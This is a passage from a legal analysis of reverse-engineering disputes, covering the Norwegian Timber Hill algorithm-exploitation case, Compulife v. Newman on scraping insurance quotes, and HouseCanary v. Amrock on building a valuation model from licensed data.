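|---|---|---|
| Episodes charged | 42 | 30 |
| Period | November 2007 to March 2008 | January to March 2008 |
| Gain before commission | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |
| Suspended prison sentence | 120 days | 90 days |
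| Confiscation | 165,000 kroner | 105,000 kroner |

Together they had made almost 400,000 kroner (about $75,000 at the time), or roughly 5,500 kroner an episode. Oslo's district court convicted both in October 2010. They appealed, eventually disputing only the law, and an appeal court acquitted them in October 2011. The prosecutors then appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal on 2 May 2012.

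### False signals or fair trades

Norway's Securities Trading Act, which followed a European directive of 2003, prohibited trades that were likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a security, or that secured an abnormal or artificial price. The prosecutors argued that the small purchases falsely signalled interest in the shares, because the men bought them only to move the price.

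The defence answered that the men had given nobody false information and had not used financial power to force the price. It said their trades were real and had helped the market by exposing a bad participant. Veiby's lawyer accepted that his client had worked out how the algorithm would react, but denied that this was manipulation, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*.

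Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor who argued the case, stresses in the summary *Robotsaken* that all five judges found a breach of the Act's wording. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, saw nothing misleading in ordinary speculation on price swings, but these traders had created the swing themselves. Two expert witnesses thought a rational observer would see through the pattern, because nobody who wanted the shares would leave some unbought and then pay more. Webster replied that this took a trained eye, particularly as other traders could see only which broker had handled the orders, not that one customer was behind them all.

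The artificial prices lasted only minutes, but that did not help the two traders either. In July 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time. That case concerned a trader who held a share's price at €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, after which the price settled at €80.15.

Webster nevertheless acquitted the two traders, though with some doubt. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but that legislators did not mean to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who splits up a large order to hide its size. This misleads others about demand, yet everyone considers it legitimate.

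Larsen and Veiby were harder to excuse, since they had plainly meant to move the price and had no worthier purpose. Webster weighed this against the view of the experts and many market participants that such trading was generally accepted. The men had also acted openly and on a small scale, and Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices after every trade regardless of size, which made the market more efficient. She reasoned that a firm may sensibly run an imperfect algorithm and accept occasional losses to alert traders as a cost of automation. She was reluctant to use criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to a programmed pattern.

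Judge Tønder and one colleague dissented and would have convicted the two men. Tønder thought they should have told the regulator about the weakness instead of exploiting it for months. He also rejected the comparison with taking advantage of a bad trader, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, while the algorithm kept trading until somebody responsible for it noticed, and meanwhile showed everyone false prices.

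The majority's weakest point is probably its finding that the trades had little potential to harm others. Webster relied on the experts' opinion that other traders had not taken the small purchases as a sign that the price should be higher. Tønder pointed out that the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products. This suggests that the effects reached beyond Timber Hill, though it doesn't prove a loss.

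### What the charge protected

Nobody accused Larsen or Veiby of stealing a trade secret. They had learned the rule from their own trades and from public prices, and they did not use it to build a rival market-making system. According to Kjøde, the district court noted that the men were charged with misleading the market rather than Timber Hill.

Market-manipulation law therefore restricts some uses of what a trader learns about an algorithm, but doesn't forbid learning it. In the invented example, an investor who knew the rule and wanted 2,000 shares would buy them in one order, because 200 orders of ten shares would each push the price up by half a krone. The investor would benefit from the same discovery as Larsen and Veiby without sending anyone a false signal.

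### Whether a contract could have covered it

Timber Hill had no standing agreement with the two men. They placed their orders through online brokers, and the exchange matched those orders with Timber Hill's, though some press reports described the men as using Timber Hill's online platform. Timber Hill could not have banned them from reverse engineering its algorithm without first making them its customers, and it had to trade with whoever accepted its prices.

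The two traders had contracts with their brokers. A brokerage agreement could require customers to obey market-abuse law and let the broker refuse orders or close an account. Høyesterett mentions no such term, and one that only repeated the law would have added little anyway, because the dispute was over what the law prohibited. A broader term, such as a ban on placing orders to provoke an automated response, would have covered the small purchases. But a broker earns commission on each of those purchases, and Timber Hill, which was not a party to the agreement, would normally have had no right to enforce it.

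After the convictions, many people asked the exchange whether Timber Hill had been careless in letting a machine trade this way. Prosecutors did not charge the firm, but Kjøde raised the possibility that the exchange's rules for member firms might apply to it instead.

In a more recent Norwegian case, the financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, fined a trader whose orders had repeatedly moved other participants' algorithms between March 2024 and October 2025. One of his brokers had emailed him in January 2025 about 38 occasions on which he placed orders on one side of the market, traded on the other and then cancelled the original orders. The broker cited the statutory ban on manipulation. Another broker warned him in May and October. Three firms sent the regulator eight reports of suspicious trading over 19 months, according to Beichmann and Skaane (2026), in *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon*.

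### Whether newer European rules would change the result

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation replaced the 2003 directive. According to Europalov, it took effect in the EU in July 2016 and in January 2021 under the agreement that extends single-market law to Norway. A Norwegian law commission, quoted by the regulator Finanstilsynet, observed that the regulation keeps most of the old definition of manipulation. Finanstilsynet reads the new definition as requiring no intention to move the price. The regulation also adds examples of abusive strategies, including orders placed to create or worsen a trend, and expressly covers algorithmic trading.

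The trader in the recent case used a cheaper method than Larsen and Veiby, who had to pay for every share they used to move the price. He moved it with orders that he could cancel at no cost before anyone accepted them. On the morning of 12 August 2024 he placed a series of sell orders in the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore, and the lowest selling price in the market fell from 17.96 to 17.78 kroner within seconds as others undercut him. He then bought at 17.76 and began cancelling his sell orders one second later. Next he pushed the price up with buy orders and sold at 18.08. In 55 minutes he placed or changed orders 644 times but made only 33 trades, for a profit of 10,189 kroner.

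Finanstilsynet said the 2012 judgment did not help him because Larsen and Veiby had made real trades, while he had placed orders he did not intend to carry out. The regulator also said that the judgment predated the current, broader definition and that his conduct was not, in its view, generally accepted in the market.

Someone who repeated the 2007 trades exactly could still argue that every purchase was real. The Regulation's exception would not help, because it requires a legitimate reason and a practice that the national regulator has formally accepted, and Norway has accepted none, according to Finanstilsynet. The defence would again depend on the unwritten reservation that narrowly saved Larsen and Veiby. A Norwegian court might well apply it less generously now that the rules describe algorithmic strategies in more detail, and the defence would be weaker still in EU countries whose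 law has no such reservation. In Norway, a fine now looks more likely than another criminal trial, since Finanstilsynet can itself impose up to 43 million kroner, and negligence is enough. Knudsen had listed administrative penalties in 2012 among the questions the judgment left open.

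## Compulife v. Newman: scraping millions of insurance quotes

Larsen and Veiby learned Timber Hill's rule from a few trades because the rule was simple. A table of life insurance prices contains thousands of numbers, so copying it from outside takes a great many requests. In September 2016 a bot sent more than 800,000 requests to Compulife's free website for comparing life insurance prices, and a group of competitors used the quotes on their own sites. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret, even though anyone could have requested any individual quote and the website set no limit on the number of requests.

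### What Compulife sold and what it gave away

Compulife keeps a database of premium rates from more than 100 life insurers. Insurers publish most of these rates, but some share them only with firms they deal with, and some send Compulife new tables before releasing them. Robert Barney, who founded the company in 1982, enters the updates himself, sometimes monthly. Judge Newsom (2020) noted in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, the first of two appeal rulings, that only Barney knows how to operate the program he uses. Compulife encrypts the finished files.

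Customers see the quotes that the software calculates, but not the underlying rates. Insurance agents pay for licences to compare policies on their own computers or to put a quote form on their websites. According to the trial court's 2021 findings, customers may not duplicate or reverse engineer the software, or supply quotes to other people's websites without permission. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a request for Supreme Court review, reprints those findings.

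Compulife also runs Term4Sale, a free public website. A visitor enters a postcode, date of birth, sex, smoking status, health class, type of policy and amount of cover. The site returns quotes from many insurers and names up to three local agents, who pay Compulife for the referrals. These referral fees brought in $125,000 to $150,000 a year. The quotes came from the same database that agents paid to use, but visitors to Term4Sale had not signed a licence.

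### Access by email

David Rutstein ran two websites that competed with Compulife. One, NAAIP, gave insurance agents free web pages with a quote engine and took a share of the commission when visitors bought a policy. The other, BeyondQuotes, sold agents the details of people who had asked for quotes.

In August 2011 Rutstein emailed Compulife to ask for help setting up a quote form. He wrote that he had an account through one of its customers and worked with another. A Compulife executive thought he was a customer's web designer and sent him the code. For several years Rutstein's sites got their quotes from a copy of the database that MSCC, a software company with a Compulife licence, kept on its own server.

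A customer told Barney about NAAIP in April 2015. Barney ran a quote there and recognised the insurer and product names, which appeared exactly as he had typed them. When MSCC disabled the account behind the quotes, Rutstein's sites immediately stopped producing them. Compulife's quotes reappeared on NAAIP in June, so Compulife added a hidden watermark to its quotes.

### Four days of automated requests

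The defendants then hired a programmer, whom witnesses called Natal or Matal, to extract quotes from an existing website. From 1 to 4 September 2016, a single internet address in Jerusalem sent requests to Term4Sale at a rate of about 2.5 a second, assuming the bot never paused. Each request was a line of text with a value for every field on the form, and the bot changed one value at a time until it had worked through the combinations. It did this for two postcodes, one in the Bronx and one in Boca Raton, Florida. Compulife uses the postcode to decide which insurers' policies to quote, because insurers don't sell every policy in every state.

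The form offered two sexes, two answers about smoking and four health classes, and the code that the defendants had copied listed eight policy lengths. Suppose the bot also tried 60 ages and 40 amounts of cover. For two postcodes, the number of combinations is

2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 8 × 60 × 40 = 614,400.

That is the same order of magnitude as the actual number of requests, which Compulife put at 870,000. The bot could keep the total this low only by trying one or two birthdays for each age. Trying all 365 would have required 224 million requests and taken nearly three years at the same pace.

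A full set of quotes can replace the rate tables, because a website that stores the quote for every combination of inputs doesn't need to calculate anything. The defendants loaded the quotes into their own database and used each visitor's details to look up the matching ones. They could also have calculated the rates from the quotes. Suppose an insurer charges a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke $0.60 a year for every $1,000 of cover, plus a flat fee of $60. Her quote is $210 for $250,000 of cover and $360 for $500,000. Dividing the $150 difference by 250 gives the rate of $0.60, and subtracting 250 × $0.60 from the first quote leaves the $60 fee. If an insurer charges lower rates for larger policies, the calculation would take two quotes in each price band.

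The copy covered only New York and Florida, and it started going out of date as soon as insurers changed their rates. At the bot's pace, copying all 50 states would have taken about 100 days, and Barney might have updated the original three times by then.

Nobody knows exactly how many quotes the defendants took, because they deleted the data files. Compulife multiplied the 870,000 requests by a typical 50 quotes per reply to reach 43.5 million. Moses Newman, the programmer who loaded the files into NAAIP's database, testified that the database held "three million or so". Both figures could be right if the defendants kept only three or four quotes from each reply. The trial court found that the number was between the two.

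The source was much less in doubt. NAAIP's quotes matched Term4Sale's, except that NAAIP rounded them down to whole dollars. Compulife's expert also found the watermark in NAAIP's quotes. The defendants' software contained 111 of the codes that Barney had invented for insurance companies. The codes were arbitrary, so a competitor working independently would have had no reason to choose the same ones.

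### The rulings from 2018 to 2025

Compulife sued over the email and the scraping, alleging trade secret misappropriation and copyright infringement, among other claims. It lost on every claim in March 2018. The judge accepted that the database was a trade secret, but reasoned that the defendants could not have misappropriated it by scraping quotes that were available to everyone.

The Eleventh Circuit set aside the trade secret and copyright rulings in May 2020. Judge Newsom, writing for the court, agreed that no single quote was a trade secret, but held that the trial judge should have considered whether the defendants had taken enough quotes to acquire a substantial part of the database, and whether they had used improper means. The law protects compilations, and that protection would be worthless if a competitor could lawfully take one entry at a time until it had them all.

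On improper means, Newsom wrote that Compulife had given the public implicit permission to collect as many quotes as humanly possible, but that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". He compared the bot to the aircraft in a 1970 case, in which photographers flew over DuPont's unfinished methanol plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. They flew in public airspace and broke no aviation rule, but the court still held that their method was improper. Newsom did not decide whether the scraping was also improper and sent that question back for a new trial.

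In July 2021 a different judge, Bruce Reinhart, found for Compulife on the trade secret claims. Judge Brasher upheld that result in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* on 1 August 2024. He stressed that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the modern internet depends on it. But he wrote that these defendants had gone further by copying the order of Compulife's code and using it to extract millions of quotes.

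Brasher admitted that nobody knew what percentage of the database the defendants had taken. He concluded that they had taken enough to be a competitive threat, partly because Compulife's sales had fallen. Between 2012 and 2019, fewer agents took free trials of the software, fewer of those went on to a four-month subscription, and fewer subscribers became paying customers. This decline is weak evidence about the scraping because it covers years when Rutstein's sites were using the licensed copy, and Compulife acknowledged that new competitors may have taken some of its customers. The number and range of the quotes are better evidence, since a grid covering two states is a substantial part of any national price table.

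The court awarded $184,225.87 in compensation and $368,451.74 in punitive damages. The compensation equals the sum of two amounts in the 2021 findings: $108,406.87 that an insurance wholesaler paid for sales through NAAIP, and $75,819 that an agent paid for leads from BeyondQuotes. The court therefore appears to have based the compensation on what the defendants earned rather than what Compulife lost. The punitive damages are double the compensation, the most the federal statute allows.

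Each of the four defendants is liable for the full amount, including Rutstein's son Binyomin, who had let his father use his insurance licence. On the day of Brasher's ruling, the same appeals court refused to make the insurer Zurich pay the judgment, according to Law360's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman, et al*.

Copyright did not help Compulife. The defendants had copied 84% of the code behind its quote form, but most of what they copied, such as the field name "BirthYear", was too obvious or too standard to protect. Only 27 of the code's 347 lines were both copied and protectable. On appeal, Judge Brasher asked the trial court to consider whether the arrangement of the code as a whole deserved protection. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (S.D. Fla. 2025), Judge Reinhart decided that it did not.

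The Supreme Court declined on 24 February 2025 to review Brasher's trade secret ruling, so the ruling stands, but it binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) points out that whether scraping is lawful remains unsettled, because courts elsewhere may disagree.

### Lawful by hand, unlawful by robot

Binyomin Rutstein had asked the Supreme Court to decide whether something people can lawfully do by hand can become unlawful when a robot does it. His lawyers, Diaz and colleagues, argued that the federal statute excludes "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means. On their reading, a court can't treat a method as improper if it breaks no other law. The DuPont ruling that Newsom and Brasher relied on predates the statute by 46 years.

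The appeals court never fully answered this argument. Newsom mentioned the exclusion in a footnote, then assumed that federal and Florida law set the same standard because both sides seemed to agree. Even if the defendants had won this point, they might still have lost, because Compulife had also won under Florida's statute, whose definition of improper means has no such exclusion.

Diaz and colleagues also cited two decisions that treated the scraping of public information as harmless. In one, the court compared it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Both decisions applied computer-access law, so they don't show that a scraper may copy a secret compilation. The lawyers made a stronger argument about a 2003 case that Newsom called the closest to Compulife's. The bot in that case took a list of physicians that visitors needed a password to see, whereas anyone could get quotes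 from Term4Sale.

The number of quotes taken has to matter when a court decides whether a defendant took the secret at all, because the secret is the compilation and one quote reveals almost nothing about it. But that number is a poor test of whether the method was wrongful. If 10,000 people had each typed in 87 requests, they would have collected the same quotes, and Newsom thought manual collection was unlikely ever to be improper. So the objection that the ruling makes lawful access unlawful by quantity alone is only partly right. The court did not specify in either appeal how many automated requests are too many.

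Brasher tried to base the result on something besides quantity by calling the defendants' behaviour deceptive. His example was that they had formatted their requests exactly as Compulife's code did. But Term4Sale responds only to requests in that format, and an ordinary visitor's browser sends the same fields, which Diaz and colleagues note anyone can find by viewing the page's source. The defendants arguably did deceive Compulife by using a bot to pose as hundreds of thousands of nonexistent shoppers, but Brasher didn't rely on that. The clearest lie in the case was in Rutstein's email, which got him the licensed copy and had nothing to do with the public website.

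The comparison with DuPont is also imperfect. DuPont had not invited anyone to look at its plant, and the 1970 court thought that requiring it to build a temporary roof would be too expensive. Compulife invited the public to request quotes and could have limited those requests cheaply. Newsom answered that a method of spying can be improper even if the owner took no precautions against that method. This rule protects owners who fail to foresee a new technique, but scraping was not new by 2016.

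Applied to models, a test based on what a human could collect oddly protects large tables better than compact formulas. At one minute per request, one person working full time would need about seven years to make 870,000 requests, but only 19 hours to make the 1,150 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used to copy a credit model. A rival could type those queries by hand and stay within the implicit permission that Newsom described.

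Such a rival could also argue that it had reverse engineered the model, which trade secret law permits. The Compulife defendants never made that argument, and Newsom left the question open. The argument would have fit their conduct poorly, since they had stored the quotes without working out how Compulife produced them.

### What an express ban would have added

According to the 2021 findings, which were based on trial testimony, Term4Sale placed no limits before September 2016 on how many quotes a visitor could generate or how the visitor used them. Compulife added a user agreement only after the scraping, as Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) also reports.

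Terms banning automated access would have contradicted the idea that the public had permission to collect quotes in bulk, and given the courts a firmer reason to call the bot improper than the order of its fields. They could also have supported a separate claim for breach of contract. For that claim, Compulife would not have needed to prove that its database was secret or that the defendants had taken a substantial part of it, because the first automated request would have broken the agreement. A ban on competing products would also have covered quotes that a rival collected by hand. Either ban would have helped only if a court found that the defendants had agreed to the terms, which is often disputed for websites.

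Even with an enforceable contract, Compulife would probably have recovered less by suing for breach, because American courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract, and these made up two-thirds of the award. A contract claim also might not have covered some of the defendants. Natal sent the requests, and Binyomin Rutstein may never have visited Term4Sale, but trade secret law still made Binyomin liable for the whole sum. Compulife's existing licences forbade its customers to share the quote engine, but they did not bind David Rutstein, who was not a customer and had signed nothing.

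After the scraping, Compulife also changed its software to slow down and return fewer results when more than five requests arrive within a second. A bot that kept to the 2016 average of 2.5 requests a second would not trigger this limit, so Compulife would have to rely on its new terms to forbid it and on its watermark to show where the quotes had gone.

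## HouseCanary v. Amrock: a licensed home-valuation model and a rival built beside it

The people who copied Compulife's quotes had never signed its licence, but Amrock, an American title insurance and appraisal company, signed three contracts with HouseCanary, a young property-data firm. Together, the contracts forbade Amrock to reverse engineer HouseCanary's technology or build products from its data. Amrock's staff worked on their own valuation models while HouseCanary was supplying the data, and finished one soon after the relationship ended. Juries in 2018 and 2026 both found that Amrock had misappropriated trade secrets, but an appeal court threw out the first award and Amrock is contesting the second.

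Amrock went by the name Title Source when the dispute began. It is now Rocket Close, part of the mortgage group Rocket Companies.

### What HouseCanary built

HouseCanary started in October 2013. Its co-founder Chris Stroud spent two years compiling a data dictionary, a 200-page list of attributes that help determine a property's value. He drew on at least ten sources, including the data company now called Black Knight. He also built a home price index covering 20,000 postal areas. Justice Watkins (2020) describes these and the firm's other products in the first appeal ruling, *Title Source, Inc. v. HouseCanary, Inc.*

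The firm then developed three AVMs. The first was a regression, a method that typically estimates a price from a weighted sum of a home's features. The second, Cascade, combined Stroud's index with two models licensed from Black Knight. When Amrock tested Cascade against its own past appraisals, Cascade was more accurate than the service Amrock was then using and could value more of the homes. The third used machine learning and did better still.

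HouseCanary also worked on two scores. A similarity score rates how alike two homes are, from 1 to 100. A complexity score estimates how difficult a home will be to appraise, and so how skilled the appraiser needs to be. Amrock had a few hundred staff appraisers and about 20,000 contractors, so it could use a complexity score to assign work.

Amrock received much of this information in Value Reports. Each report contained up to 1,000 lines about one property and its local market, including similarity scores for 10 to 30 comparable homes.

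### The three contracts

Amrock originally wanted an iPad app to help its appraisers work faster. The two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement while they explored the idea, then a software licence, and later an amendment that added the Value Reports.

| Date | Contract | What Amrock agreed not to do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Non-disclosure agreement | Reverse engineer HouseCanary's confidential information, or develop software that derived from it or used it |
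| January 2015 | Software licence | Reverse engineer the app or try to discover its source code |
| November 2015 | Amendment to the licence | Use HouseCanary's data to create a database or derivative products without written consent |

The licence's own ban probably would not have covered model extraction, because someone can train a model on Value Reports without looking for the app's source code. But the licence also incorporated the non-disclosure agreement, whose wider ban covered any confidential information. The amendment resembles a competing-product ban and is the easiest of the three to apply to a copied model, because HouseCanary would only have to show that Amrock built a product from the data.

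Under the January licence, Amrock was to pay a fee for each appraisal completed with the app. The amendment replaced this with a flat rate, which was $5 million a year according to *HouseCanary, Amrock $740M Trade Secrets Case Heads Back to Trial Court* (Casady, 2022). It also gave HouseCanary a licence to use Amrock's historical appraisals, which HouseCanary thought were worth tens of millions of dollars a year. A company that trains valuation models needs data on homes whose values are already known, and Amrock had a lot of it.

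### What Amrock's emails revealed

Amrock repeatedly assured HouseCanary that it did not intend to develop valuation models, but one of its modellers, Tianqi "Ryan" Yang, was working on one before and after the January licence. HouseCanary sent Amrock the data dictionary in April 2015. In August, Yang told his supervisor, Bryan Wang, that he was struggling to list the data the model needed, and Wang suggested checking HouseCanary's dictionary. Less than two hours later, Yang sent back a spreadsheet that listed the dictionary and two public surveys as sources.

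In December, Wang proposed that Amrock could develop its own AVM, similarity score and complexity score once it had received enough of HouseCanary's data. Another team leader joked about naming the project "the Birdcage" because it was capturing HouseCanary's data. By then Amrock had signed the amendment, which banned it from creating a database without consent. It still arranged to send the data to a "Data Warehouse" and a "Model Database".

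Between January and May 2016, Amrock downloaded 150,000 Value Reports. In March, one employee told colleagues that Yang was using HouseCanary's data to develop a complexity model and would keep training it as about 2,000 files arrived each day. On 31 March, Yang circulated a spreadsheet for the model that listed HouseCanary as the source of ten types of information, including "Complexity Score".

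On the same day, Amrock asked HouseCanary to sign a second amendment, which would have required HouseCanary to hand over its formulas and lifted the restrictions on reverse engineering and derivative products. HouseCanary refused. The request suggests that Amrock knew the existing contracts forbade what it wanted to do, though a cautious company might also have wanted clearer permission for something it believed it could already do.

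The number of downloads would have been weak evidence without the emails. Amrock was entitled to Value Reports, and a company that arranges appraisals across the country might reasonably request thousands a week. HouseCanary's system logged the address in each request, who made it and whether it succeeded, but HouseCanary could not tell from the log whether Amrock then sent the report to an appraiser or added it to a training set.

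After HouseCanary refused the second amendment, Amrock began sending many more requests that failed, with addresses such as "Billy's Nerf Gun" and "99999 Anywhere Street Fricker". These were useless for extraction because they returned only errors. But each error lowered HouseCanary's hit rate, the share of properties it could value, and Amrock could terminate the contract if that rate fell too low. If HouseCanary had valued 950 of 1,000 real homes, adding 100 fake addresses would have cut its apparent hit rate from 95% to 86%. The amendment defined the rate by reference to residential properties, so fake addresses arguably should not have counted.

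Amrock sued HouseCanary on 12 April 2016, alleging that it had failed to deliver what it promised, and terminated the contract a week later. HouseCanary countersued.

### How Value Reports could train a model

Each report works as a query because it pairs facts about a home with HouseCanary's outputs. At 10 to 30 comparable homes per report, 150,000 reports would contain 1.5 million to 4.5 million similarity scores.

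An invented example shows how a copier could use them. Suppose the similarity score starts at 100 and loses points for differences in floor area, age and location. One report on a home lists three comparables:

| Comparable | Difference in area | Difference in age | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 2 miles | 92 |
| B | 200 square feet | None | 1 mile | 92 |
| C | None | 10 years | 1 mile | 91 |

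Comparable A loses 8 points for two miles, so the model deducts 4 points per mile. Comparable B also loses 8 points. Distance accounts for 4 of them, so 200 square feet account for the other 4. Comparable C loses 9 points, of which 5 are for ten years. The copier now has the full rule, which deducts 4 points per mile, 2 per 100 square feet and half a point per year.

A real similarity score would probably use more features and combine them in a more complex way, so a copier would train a model on the scores instead of solving for each weight by hand. Millions of scored pairs would make that training much easier. The pairs would also come from the neighbourhoods where Amrock did business, which is where it would want a copy to match the original.

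The value estimates would have been less useful to Amrock than the complexity scores. A model trained on the estimates would also learn HouseCanary's mistakes, and Amrock could instead train on values set by its own appraisers. It had no equivalent of its own for the complexity scores. This fits the emails from March 2016, in which Yang was training the complexity model on HouseCanary's data.

Bulk reports can also be valuable for the facts they contain, even without any modelling. HouseCanary claimed its data compilation as a separate trade secret. But 150,000 reports would be a poor substitute for a national database. Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary files for bankruptcy as it chases a $260m payday* (2026) puts HouseCanary's current coverage at more than 136 million homes, about 900 times the number of reports.

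### The in-house model and Amrock's defence

After ending the contract, Amrock asked an employee named Claude Wang to build an automated valuation model (AVM). He had never worked on one, so he searched for published research. He finished the model, MyAVM, in two months. He testified that he built it himself from Amrock's appraisals and public data, without anything from HouseCanary. His data dictionary took him "just a few minutes".

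HouseCanary pointed to Yang's role in MyAVM. Claude Wang said that Yang had only collected public demographic data, but Amrock's internal documents showed that Yang had also worked on the appraisal data and the user interface. When Claude Wang presented MyAVM at a company conference in August 2016, his slides listed Yang and Bryan Wang as team members, and he told the audience that Yang had developed a similarity score.

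The speed of the work is hard to interpret. Stroud said that even HouseCanary's first AVM would have taken a year or more without his price index, so two months might mean Amrock had a head start. It might equally mean that MyAVM was a simple model and that Amrock already had excellent training data. Comparing the two companies' estimates for the same homes, especially their errors, could have helped settle this, but Watkins mentions no such test in her account of the evidence. The claim that Amrock copied rested mainly on what employees had written and who had worked on both projects.

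Amrock also argued that HouseCanary had little to steal. It said the AVMs and data dictionary relied on information belonging to Black Knight, whose logo appeared on the dictionary's first 36 pages. Formulas for similarity scores were available on the internet, and Stroud himself said HouseCanary had shelved full production of its complexity score in March 2016. HouseCanary replied that it had added its own research to the outside data, developed its similarity score without using a public formula, and shown Amrock a prototype complexity score.

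Watkins held that the 2018 jury had enough evidence to find that all five things HouseCanary claimed were trade secrets: the AVMs, the two scores, the data dictionary and the data compilation. As in Compulife's case, public inputs did not defeat the claim. The evidence was thinnest for the complexity score, and relied partly on testimony that a "property score" HouseCanary had delivered was the same thing.

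Amrock's other complaint was that the app never worked. An Amrock appraiser could not complete a real appraisal with an early version in April 2015. A year later, the app supported only one of four required government forms, and its drawing tool was disabled on the iPad. HouseCanary answered that this one form covered 80% of Amrock's market, that Amrock had asked it to work on other features first, and that the drawing tool still worked through a web browser. The jury rejected Amrock's claim for breach of contract, and the appeal court upheld that part of the verdict.

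After the 2018 trial, former HouseCanary employees supported Amrock's account, testifying that the software didn't work and alleging collusion between HouseCanary and an Amrock employee, according to Mortgage Professional. HouseCanary said the witnesses had conflicts of interest, and in January 2019 a judge refused to order a new trial. The appeal court later ordered one for a different reason, and Amrock planned to use evidence from these "whistleblowers", as Rocket Companies (2026) called them in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report.

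### The 2018 verdict and its reversal

In March 2018, the first jury awarded HouseCanary $706.2 million for trade secret misappropriation and fraud: $235.4 million in compensation and $470.8 million in punitive damages. It also awarded $201.6 million for breach of contract, but HouseCanary could not recover twice for the same loss, so it chose the larger award. Interest and legal fees brought the judgment to almost $740 million.

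The Fourth Court of Appeals in San Antonio reversed that judgment in June 2020 because of how the trial judge had instructed the jury. A single question asked whether Amrock had misappropriated HouseCanary's trade secrets. The jury could answer yes for any of these reasons:

1. Amrock acquired the secrets, knowing or having reason to know that somebody had used improper means to obtain them.
2. Amrock used improper means to learn the secrets, then used or disclosed them without consent.
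3. Amrock used or disclosed the secrets without consent, when it knew or should have known that it had received them under a duty to keep them secret or limit their use.

The judge copied the definition of improper means from the Texas Uniform Trade Secrets Act. That definition covers the same conduct as the federal one, including bribery and espionage, and adds breach of a duty to limit use or prohibit discovery of a secret. Watkins accepted that it was legally correct. But a judge should leave out any part for which the jury has heard no evidence, and nobody had shown that Amrock used bribery or espionage.

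The reference to breach of a duty was a bigger problem. HouseCanary had spent much of the seven-week trial arguing that Amrock broke its promises about how it would use the data. Watkins held that a breach counts as improper means only if the defendant acquired the secret through it. HouseCanary had willingly handed over its data under the contracts, and any breaches it had proved came later. The jury had answered only one broad question, so she could not tell whether it had relied on those later breaches, and Texas law required a new trial as a result.

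Orrick's *The $740 Million Jury Question* (2020) describes the evidence at trial as robust, and the error may have made little difference to the verdict. A juror who believed that Amrock had used the secrets in breach of its promises could have found misappropriation for the third reason, which doesn't require improper means. But finding a breach is not quite the same as finding misappropriation, because a juror might have thought that Amrock broke the amendment merely by storing reports in a database, without using a trade secret to develop anything.

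The fraud award had a similar defect. The Texas statute displaces other claims for the same taking of a trade secret, so HouseCanary could not also sue for fraud over that taking. It could still sue for fraud over Amrock's promises to pay for the app and share its appraisal data. The jury had answered a single question covering both sets of allegations, so the fraud claim needed a new trial too.

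At Amrock's request, the Texas Fourth Court of Appeals withdrew this opinion and issued a new one, *Title Source, Inc. v. HouseCanary, Inc* (2020), on 26 August 2020. The court again reversed the trade secret and fraud awards, but it now required HouseCanary either to accept the jury's contract findings or to retry every claim. It reasoned that the claims relied partly on the same facts, so a second jury might contradict the first jury's contract findings. National Law Review's *As Texas Trade Secret Saga Continues, Two Sides Offer Contrasting Perspectives* (2021), an article by a law firm that sided with Amrock, quotes this reasoning and points out that the $201.6 million was not guaranteed, because Amrock could have appealed against a judgment on the contract claims.

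HouseCanary asked the Texas Supreme Court to intervene. That court refused in June 2022 and declined to reconsider in September.

### When a breach of contract becomes misappropriation

The Texas statute counts reverse engineering as a proper way to discover a trade secret "unless prohibited", so a contractual ban can make an otherwise lawful discovery improper. The same is true in the EU, but the US federal statute has no such exception. The law firm Finnegan presents the dispute as an example of contracts ruling out reverse engineering that would normally be "perfectly appropriate".

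But the order of events is crucial under the June 2020 opinion. HouseCanary gave Amrock the data dictionary in April 2015, and Yang used it to plan a model in August. Any breach came after Amrock had the dictionary, so Amrock could not have acquired the dictionary through that breach. HouseCanary could still claim that Amrock had used a secret in violation of its duty to limit that use.

The formula behind the similarity score is different, because HouseCanary provided the scores but resisted Amrock's repeated requests for the details behind them. Amrock received its 150,000 reports lawfully, but if it had worked out the formula from the scores in them, that reverse engineering would itself have broken the non-disclosure agreement. That should satisfy Watkins's requirement, because Amrock would not have had the formula without the breach.

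Watkins did not consider this possibility. She treated HouseCanary's evidence as showing only misuse of data that Amrock already held, and she didn't mention the bans on reverse engineering in her reasoning on misappropriation. For these reasons, and because the court withdrew it, her opinion is weak authority on whether extracting a model from licensed outputs is improper acquisition in Texas.

An owner in HouseCanary's position would do better to state exactly which secret each breach revealed. If the contract allowed the customer to download reports, downloading them reveals no new secret, however many there are. Evidence that the customer trained a model on the reports to reproduce a score would be much stronger. So would evidence that the customer lied to get the owner to hand something over, because misrepresentation is itself an improper means. HouseCanary had argued that Amrock obtained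 its secrets this way. According to Watkins, HouseCanary had resisted giving Amrock more data until Amrock promised to use it "for definition only".

Suing can also endanger the secrets. HouseCanary showed eight exhibits in open court in 2018, and Amrock argued that this proved HouseCanary had not taken reasonable care to protect its secrets. Watkins rejected the argument because the disclosure came more than a year after the alleged misappropriation. But in April 2021, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge had been wrong to seal, after the trial, exhibits that HouseCanary had already revealed. According to Casady, the trial court later sealed the same exhibits again, and Amrock appealed.

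### The 2026 retrial

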